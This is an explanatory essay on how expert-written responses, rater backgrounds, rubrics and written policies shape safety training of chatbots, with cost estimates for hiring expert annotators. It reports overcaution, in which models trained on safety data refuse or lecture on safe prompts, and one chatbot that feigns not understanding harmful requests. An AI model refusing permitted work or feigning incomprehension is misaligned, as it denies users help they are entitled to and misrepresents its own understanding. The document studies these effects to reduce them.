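A dataset of replacement responses could easily have the same gap. Experts write replacements for prompts that drew a harmful answer, so the dataset may contain only careful replies to risky messages. It would then have no example of a sad message that needs only ordinary sympathy, and a model trained on it could start giving hotline numbers to people who are merely annoyed. To prevent this, experts would also have to answer some harmless prompts, and preference pairs for those prompts should include an overcautious reply as the rejected response.

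Excess caution can also be reduced later. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human data, a mid-sized chatbot's refusal rate on safe requests fell by 16 percentage points. They had similar success with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, so a developer may not have to discard human data that has made a model too cautious.

### How few examples it takes

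An earlier experiment measured how caution grows with the amount of safety data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5, not experts, wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. General ability hardly changed. But with 2,000 examples, the main model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspect that the training set had too few such prompts, which is similar to the cause that Mu and colleagues found.

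These numbers are a weak guide to current models, which have had far more safety training before a developer adds anything. The Japanese AnswerCarefully project found no loss of usefulness with a similar number of examples, but it tested general usefulness, not responses to safe prompts that sound dangerous. The experiments consistently show that a few hundred to a couple of thousand examples can change how a model behaves. One psychologist could write that many, so one person's habits could have a noticeable effect.

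The form of the prompts also mattered. In one version, the training examples answered questions such as "How do I break into a house?", and in another, they answered the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions, because what they had learned to refuse depended partly on how a request was phrased. Similarly, if experts reply only to messages that mention suicide openly, a model may learn little about messages that only hint at it, such as the jobless man's.

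### Tone and stock phrases

Mu and colleagues warn that annotators without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases and make a model judgemental. This is plausible, but their own chatbot trained on human data is evidence that human annotators don't always have this effect. In the mid-sized version, 93.8% of its refusals had the ideal style, which excludes judgemental language, compared with 76.7% for the chatbot trained with rules and none for the one trained only for helpfulness. The annotators had detailed guidelines that told them to rate judgemental refusals lower, so the result doesn't show what would happen with vaguer guidelines.

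A moralising tone appears in the training examples for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. In one, the user asks for a list of the worst insults, and GPT-3.5 answers that it is always better to be kind and respectful. Bianchi and colleagues measured harmfulness, general quality and overcaution, but not tone, so their results don't show whether this training made the models lecture users more.

Bianchi and colleagues found that stock phrases can carry over from training data. MPT-7b-chat, an open chatbot from another developer, had trained partly on a public set of conversations in which the assistant often dodges harmful requests by pretending not to understand them. When given harmful instructions, the chatbot often replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. The researchers observed this by reading examples, and the chatbot also had other training data, but the pattern fits supervised fine-tuning,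 which copies a writer's phrasing along with the content.

### The hotline number

Some of OpenAI's annotators preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number when they ranked possible replies to users who had written about self-harm. This is the best-known example of geographic bias, but nobody has shown it in a trained model. Mu and colleagues don't report how many annotators had this preference or how often it affected the rankings. They also don't report training a model on those rankings to see whether it gave American numbers to users abroad.

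A trained model could well learn the preference through the reward model. But the other data may include enough foreign users to prevent this, or the chatbot may have already learned to match the number to the country.

A developer could test this cheaply by having the jobless man's message mention that he leaves his house in Leeds, Lagos or Lyon every morning, then counting how often the model replies with 988. Comparing the counts from before and after training on the rankings would show whether the annotators had caused the problem.

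Experts have the same kind of blind spot. A psychologist in Ohio, for example, knows American services best. But experts can correct it, as the Indian eye surgeons did when they replaced dollars with rupees in GPT-4o's drafts. Instructions can require writers to consider users in other countries, which licensing doesn't ensure.

Mu and colleagues present rules as a quicker fix than new labels. If the annotators' rankings favour the wrong suicide hotline number, the developer has to collect new rankings or correct the old ones. With rules, the developer can add a proposition that the number works in the user's country, and it applies to every answer from then on. A bad rule is more dangerous for the same reason. If the proposition were only "gives a suicide hotline number", it would reward a US number everywhere, with no dissenting annotators to dilute the effect. The researchers also caution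 that an AI grader reduces human supervision and may magnify the grader's biases.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

If a model takes on its raters' outlook, different groups of raters should produce different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) with 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany. Each participant used several five-point scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, to rate five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. In 85% of cases, people who rated the same response gave it different scores.

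Some of the differences were between social groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The percentages come from a statistical model of odds, so they are probably not differences in average scores.

The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven starting models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

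Raters' backgrounds affect the trained models, but the effect is modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the gap between the men's and women's models. Emotional awareness depended more on who did the rating. Training on everyone's ratings raised it by only about 8 points, so the 5-point gap between the liberals' and conservatives' models is large by comparison. If the same is true of experts, the choice of writers may affect the tone of a reply to the jobless man more than whether it avoids obvious harm.

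In each comparison, the model trained on the harsher group's judgements scored better. The scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standards, so they don't show that the harsher group had better standards. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a conservative participant might have preferred the replies it marked down.

An annotator's group is also a poor predictor of their individual judgments. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so two women or two conservatives often disagreed with each other. Even if a developer hires equal numbers of men and women, the dataset will still depend on which men and women are hired.

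### Majority votes and kept disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled several ratings of the same response. They trained models on toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Training data | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 24.2 |
| The average, rounded to a whole number | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One person's rating | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

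Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority votes discard. This fits the theory in one respect, since keeping all the votes preserves a 60:40 split in the training data, which a majority vote would turn into 100:0.

But the result for averages fits their conclusion less well, because an average also hides who disagreed with whom, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging does retain the strength of the judgement. If three people give a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1 and the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. The benefit may therefore come from using everyone's ratings in some form rather than from keeping the disagreement.

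The training sets also differed in size. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and people agreed completely on about 15% of the responses, or roughly 260. Training on the fully agreed responses may have done poorly simply because there were so few of them. Size can't explain why averages did so much better than one person's rating, though, since both should give one label per response.

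This is some evidence that a developer with several experts shouldn't discard the cases they disagree on, which are often the hard ones. It doesn't resolve Jafari and colleagues' objection that an average can fail to match any expert's view. Ali and colleagues measured how toxic the answers were, not whether the people who were outvoted found them acceptable.

In the same experiments, toxicity fell by 24.2 points in models trained on five-point ratings and by 19.8 points in models trained on the same ratings reduced to two categories. Specific yes-or-no questions can help experts agree, but reducing a graded judgement to yes or no may lose information that the model could have used.

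### What expert grades added to a safety classifier

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, rather than a chatbot, on experts' judgements to detect harmful advice. They needed it for a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o. Most talked about personal problems, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests.

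Nine expert advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped write rubrics with five levels of harm, from 0 (insignificant) to 4 (severe). GPT-4 then generated 6,707 examples, each with a user's message, a piece of advice and an intended level of harm. Two professionals graded each example independently, and a third resolved the disagreement if their grades were more than one level apart. The experts did not write safe replacements for the advice.

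The team fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on these grades. It then sorted unseen examples into safe (levels 0 and 1) and harmful (levels 3 and 4) with 96% accuracy. Without fine-tuning, it scored 77%. GPT-4o, which is much larger and had no special training for the task, scored 93%.

The fine-tuned model's gain of 19 points over the untrained model is large, but its lead over GPT-4o amounts to about 13 of the 440 test examples. The test left out level 2, the borderline category, and 423 examples on which the graders differed most. When tested on all five levels, the fine-tuned model was right 70% of the time.

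The grades were less consistent than these results suggest. Cohen's kappa between graders was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and only 0.11 for mental health. Kappa usually treats grades of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, which makes these figures look worse than they would on a yes-or-no scale. Even so, a classifier can reach 96% on the clear cases while the graders it learned from disagree about many of the others.

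To make the labels more reliable, Luettgau and colleagues ignored grades from anyone whose kappa was below 0.21. The average for mental health was well below that, so this rule may have removed many of the mental health graders. Graders can have a low kappa because they are careless or because they have a different view of what counts as harmful. If many were excluded for holding a different view, the classifier learned the view of the graders who agreed. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't compare classifiers trained with and without the excluded graders.

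It is also unclear how much of the 19 points came from expertise. GPT-4 had written each example to match an intended level of harm, so the texts may contain clues to that level. A classifier trained on the same examples, but with the intended levels instead of the experts' grades, might have done nearly as well. The researchers do not report this test, which would show what the experts added.

Pareto, the company that recruited the graders, gives a more enthusiastic account in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*. It presents the result as proof that expert insight beats scale and does not mention the low agreement. It also states that no harmful message reached the participants. In the trial, the program replaced any reply the classifier flagged. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 22 people would otherwise have received potentially harmful advice. They report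 no similar check of the replies the classifier let through, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

### One counsellor's style

Evidence that a model takes on a professional framework is even thinner. In the closest experiment, *PsyDT*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to copy one qualified counsellor in China, who held twelve 50-minute text sessions with twelve volunteers. GPT-4 summarised the counsellor's language and methods, then wrote 5,000 imaginary conversations in the same style. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these conversations.

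In all twelve sessions, the counsellor used rational emotive behaviour therapy, which helps people identify and dispute irrational beliefs. This approach shaped all 5,000 conversations, although other counsellors might have worked differently with many of the same clients. Two language models rated the imaginary conversations as about 70% similar to the real sessions, a higher score than conversations produced by two other methods received. This score is for the training data, not the finished model's replies.

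The study turned a dozen of one counsellor's sessions into thousands of examples, and nobody reading the dataset would see that a different counsellor might have listened for longer before disputing anything. Xie and colleagues consider the single style an advantage. They argue that models trained on a mixture of counselling styles give unstable replies, and that clients should be able to choose a style that suits them. A consistent style may be better for a client who has chosen it, but the jobless man will probably get whatever style the developer's writers had.

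Since the researchers copied only one counsellor, the study can't show how much the result depends on which counsellor they chose. A second counsellor's data might have produced a very different model, or one that users couldn't tell apart from the first.

### The experiment that is missing

No study seems to have trained matched models on replacement responses by different experts, although a limited search could have missed one. In a fairly simple experiment, twelve psychologists would each answer the same 500 messages, most of which had drawn a harmful reply and some of which were harmless. They would have the same short instructions and length limit, and would not see a model's draft or each other's replies.

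The experiment should use at least four psychologists from each of three clinical frameworks, and select them by their answers to concrete questions, such as whether a chatbot should ask about suicide before giving a phone number. With only one psychologist per framework, it would be impossible to separate the framework's influence from that psychologist's personal habits, as it was with the three-psychiatrist panel.

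The researchers would then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each psychologist's replies, with identical settings. Results vary somewhat between runs, so they would repeat each training run several times. They would also split each psychologist's replies in half and train a model on each half. The difference between those two models would show how much variation to expect when the writer stays the same.

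Next, all the models would answer several hundred new messages. For each habit, the researchers could calculate how much of the difference between two writers had carried over:

$$c = \frac{m_A - m_B}{h_A - h_B}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the shares of replies in which psychologists A and B show the habit, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the shares for the models trained on their work. If A gives a hotline number in 80% of replies and B in 30%, and their models do so in 70% and 40%, then $c$ is (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 0.6. A value near 1 would mean that the models copied the difference almost completely, and a value near 0 would mean that earlier training had overridden it.

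With 200 test messages, the margin of error for the gap between two models would be at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 30-point gap in this example. Detecting smaller gaps would require more messages, and 800 would halve the margin.

Counting habits wouldn't show whether they matter, so psychologists who wrote none of the replies should also judge whether they would accept each model's answers, without knowing which model produced them. The researchers could then repeat the training with the same replies as the chosen responses in preference pairs, and with a mixture of all twelve writers' replies. Training on the mixture would also test the claim that combining styles makes a model unstable.

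A developer could use the result to decide how to choose writers. If models trained on different psychologists' responses differed no more than models trained on two halves of one psychologist's responses, a few careful writers would be enough. If the differences depended on the psychologists' clinical frameworks, the developer would need writers from each framework, or would have to choose one framework openly. If they depended on the individual psychologist, only more writers would help.

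## What expert responses cost and what can replace them

Developers who want more writers usually find them through companies that hire professionals by the hour, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI. The experts write answers, grade them and draft rubrics. Pay rates are rarely listed separately for these jobs, and no published rate is specifically for writing safe replacement responses.

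### Advertised rates and rates paid

The highest reported pay rates apply to only a few jobs. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the top rate at $1,000.

Ordinary listings offer much less. Fortune (2026) looked at Mercor's job listings in January, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed rates that Bloomberg had found in recruiters' advertisements in October. The December figures come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which a job board calculates each platform's median:

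| Date | Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Mercor listings, from bilingual experts to finance experts | $10 to $150 |
| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 |
| October 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| December 2026 | Medicine and nursing (medians of 15 platforms) | $37 to $180 |
| December 2026 | Law (medians of 11 platforms) | $20 to $141 |
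| December 2026 | Testing models for safety flaws, roles open to US residents | $50 to $150 |

The $400 is a maximum for one specialty, while the median on the best-paying platform for law was $141. Pay varies partly because platforms hire in different countries.

There are fewer figures for what experts earn, and most come from the companies. Fortune found an average of $86 an hour on Mercor's website, and Mercor has also published an average contracted rate of $90. A Financial Times profile, as summarised by the newsletter Ben's Bites, gave an average of $95, with radiologists earning up to $375. It also reported that Mercor pays about $2 million a day to roughly 30,000 experts. At $95 an hour, that is about 21,000 hours a day, or just under five hours a week for each expert.

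So a good hourly rate can still mean a small income. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for The Verge. Longreads, which recommends his article, describes the work as low-paying and precarious. Such work may mostly attract people with free time, who aren't necessarily typical of their profession.

The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering PhD-level questions, including one about how to test variants in the DNA that regulates genes. Each question took about two hours on average, so an answer cost about $200 in pay. OpenAI used the answers to improve how its models handle similar questions. The NGO operators who replied to hate speech took only about eight minutes to write one or two sentences. A careful reply to the jobless man would probably take between eight minutes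 and two hours.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants psychologists to answer 5,000 prompts, pays them $150 an hour and allows 20 minutes for each reply. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs grow:

| Plan | Average pay per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One author for each prompt | $50 | $250,000 |
| Two authors for each prompt, and ten minutes of adjudication | $125 | $625,000 |
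| One author for each prompt, plus a second author and a five-minute comparison by another expert on 500 prompts | $56.25 | $281,250 |

The total cost depends heavily on the time allowed per reply. At $150 an hour, the cost of the single-author plan would fall to $100,000 with eight minutes per reply and rise to $1.5 million with two hours.

Using two authors throughout costs two and a half times as much as using one and produces the same number of finished answers. For the same $625,000, single authors could answer 12,500 prompts. A manager who counts training examples will choose the 12,500, and the finished dataset will not show where a second author would have disagreed. Even a developer who pays for two authors may keep only the settled text. The extra $375,000 might then improve the answers, but nobody could work out from that text how often the authors had differed.

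Measuring disagreement requires a second author for only a sample of the prompts. Checking a random 500 of the 5,000 adds 12.5% to the cost of the single-author plan. If the comparing expert found a serious difference in a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same people write many of the replies. Checking all 5,000 would narrow the margin to about 1 point, but few decisions would need that much precision.

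Cost is also a poor excuse for the largest developers. *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. At that rate, its clients were spending $625,000 in less than two hours. That sum matters far more to a university group, yet academic researchers have published many of the agreement figures that exist. Large developers may be deterred more by the awkwardness of explaining a low figure.

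### Costs beyond pay

Sacra also estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's clients pay. The remainder has to cover recruitment, vetting and management. At those shares, $250,000 in pay would cost the developer between $357,000 and $417,000. Having a second person spend five minutes checking each response would add $62,500 in pay.

Writers also need time to learn the instructions. Paying them for ninety minutes of preparation, the time the three psychiatrists spent together on their rubric, would cost $2,250 for ten writers and $45,000 for 200. The larger group is probably worth the money, because ten people's habits are weak evidence of the profession's norm, however much they write.

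Not every company pays for preparation. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers in general, covers unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protections. Both would matter for experts who answer messages about suicide or violence. Writing 5,000 replies would take 1,667 hours, or 167 hours for each of ten psychologists, which is more than four working weeks. The NGOs limited their operators to three hours at a time. With one such session a day, each psychologist would need 56 working days. One paid hour of supervision or rest for every ten hours of writing would add $25,000.

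A change of policy can make responses that experts have already written wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI revised its rules on illicit behaviour. Under the old rules, a model refused any request that came too close to seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new rules depend on how much the answer would help someone do harm, so a model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not detailed guidance. If an expert had refused a request for that overview, the refusal would have followed the old policy, but training on it now would teach the model to be overcautious.

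If such a change affected 1,000 of the 5,000 responses, experts would have to check all 5,000 to find them. At two minutes per response, this would cost $25,000. Rewriting the 1,000 affected responses would cost another $50,000, and the developer would also have to retrain the model.

### Editing a model's draft

Having experts edit model drafts changes the process least, since they still approve every text. Researchers studying hate speech adopted this method early. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton and colleagues (2021) had a model draft hateful statements and replies, which reviewers then edited. The researchers retrained the model on the edited pairs before each new round and finished with about 5,000 pairs.

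If a psychologist needed five minutes to check and correct each draft, 5,000 responses would cost $62,500, a quarter of the cost of writing them. But a psychologist could also finish quickly by barely reading the drafts, and would be more tempted to do so if paid per draft rather than per hour.

Experts who edit a model's draft tend to anchor on it and keep its choices, which hides some of their disagreement. To measure how much they agree, the developer would still have to pay some of them to write replies without a draft.

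### Fourteen responses for 8,019 prompts

Experts can also write a few model answers that a developer reuses many times. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to requests that a model should refuse, in five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. The team wrote 14 responses based on established methods such as Psychological First Aid, and an expert in psychology reviewed them. The team then assigned the responses to 8,019 prompts from existing safety datasets, so each response answers 573 prompts on average. At the rates in the illustrative budget, writing 14 responses would cost $700, compared with about $401,000 for writing a separate response to every prompt.

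Every response has the same four parts: a supportive refusal, a short step to calm the person down or help them cope, a referral to outside help, and an encouraging closing line. The researchers tried two ways of teaching this to Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model. One was to put the whole framework into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The other was to fine-tune the model on 7,019 of the pairs, after another model had generated a chain of reasoning leading to each response.

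A larger model graded the answers to 500 unseen prompts on whether they refused, used a psychological method, referred the person elsewhere, and were relevant. With the new system prompt, the average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because the system prompt contains instructions to do most of what the grader rewards. The study doesn't show whether people in distress would find the answers more helpful.

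Fine-tuning led to refusals and referrals in nearly every answer but made the answers less relevant, as one would expect when hundreds of different prompts share the same target text. The behaviour also transferred poorly to other kinds of prompts. Barmina and colleagues recommend more varied training data so that models learn to use refusals and referrals selectively. The 14 responses were therefore a much better basis for instructions than for supervised fine-tuning.

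To choose the grader, Barmina and colleagues compared the scores of three large models with those of two students on 50 answers. One was a doctoral student in psychology who had also reviewed the criteria, and the other studied business informatics. The best grader's kappa was 0.57 with one student and 0.61 with the other. Its overall rank correlation with each was at least 0.90, but this may be inflated. Two criteria are scored 0 or 1 and two are scored from 1 to 5, so if the researchers pooled them, the difference in scales alone would raise the correlation. They use the grader only to compare their own systems and don't claim that it is as reliable as a human. Neither student was a practising clinician, so the figures don't measure agreement with clinicians.

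With the template, the disagreement shifts to which four parts a response should have. The template requires a referral but has no separate place for a question about suicide, so it favours responses like the hotline reply. Only one expert reviewed the texts, so other psychologists had no chance to object. The template also starts with a refusal, but the jobless man hasn't asked for anything a model could refuse.

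### Writing rubrics

Writing a rubric instead of responses saves money only if the rubric covers many prompts. A psychologist who spends 20 minutes writing criteria for a single conversation costs as much as one who writes the reply, although the criteria can then help train the model on many answers to that conversation.

Experts also have to check whether the grader applies the criteria as they intended. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers by hand for their rule-based rewards. Having experts label that many answers, at five minutes each, would cost about $6,500, and the developer would need new labels whenever the rules changed substantially.

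The people who write a rubric's criteria settle some of the disagreement between experts in advance. If a criterion requires a crisis number, a psychologist who would have left it out can't overrule that during grading. Graders can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as HealthBench's physicians did. If a single model does all the grading, its grades may look consistent, but only because it applies one interpretation of the criteria to every answer.

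### Training from a written policy

A developer can avoid expert-written responses altogether by having a model generate the training examples from a policy. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 models. As Yuan and colleagues explain, the developer adds the relevant policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. A second model, which is also given the policy, removes unsafe answers. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the chatbot learns to recall the rules by itself.

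For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with an approach it calls safe-completions. The model learns to answer fully, to give general information that stays within safe limits, or to decline and suggest an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how well an answer follows the policy and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and training tries to raise their product:

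$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because $h$ is low. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative that serves the person's underlying needs.

A small change to the policy can reverse the order of two acceptable answers. In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives the question reply 0.9 and the hotline reply 0.7. If the policy requires a crisis number, the question reply's safety score might be 0.5 and the hotline reply's 1, so their rewards would be 0.45 and 0.70. If the policy instead requires a question about suicide first, the safety scores would switch and the rewards would be 0.90 and 0.35. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, it would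 give the hotline reply about 92% of the time under the crisis-number policy and less than 1% of the time under the other. A single sentence in the policy could therefore outweigh the choices thousands of individual writers would have made.

To test safe-completions, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with safe-completions and another with refusals, keeping everything else the same. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completions model was safer on ambiguous requests, such as a technical question that could come from a fireworks technician or a bomber, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because they offered alternatives instead of just refusing.

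Neither model learned from expert-written responses, so the comparison supports one way of training from policy over another. It did not test either against training on expert writing. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Someone who asks about explosives needs a different kind of answer from someone who may be suicidal, so the results are only weak evidence that a policy could replace psychologists' replies.

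This method has its clearest advantage when a policy changes, because the developer can edit the text and have a model generate new examples without finding and paying the original writers. People still have to draft the policy, test it on difficult cases and check the models that apply it, as they do for OpenAI's taxonomies for sensitive conversations.

With a policy, most disagreement happens while people draft it, and the model has to interpret whatever the wording leaves open. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules. That should help in situations its authors didn't foresee, but it leaves more for the model to settle. Two psychologists could both accept a principle such as caring about the user's wellbeing and still disagree about what Claude should say to the jobless man.

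Measuring expert disagreement before writing the policy costs much less than paying two authors per response. Paying fifty psychologists to spend two hours each answering concrete questions and judging sample replies would cost $15,000. The developer would learn whether they split 90:10 or 50:50 on asking about suicide before giving a number, and how many would find the other approach unacceptable. The developer would still have to choose a rule, but could publish the split alongside it.
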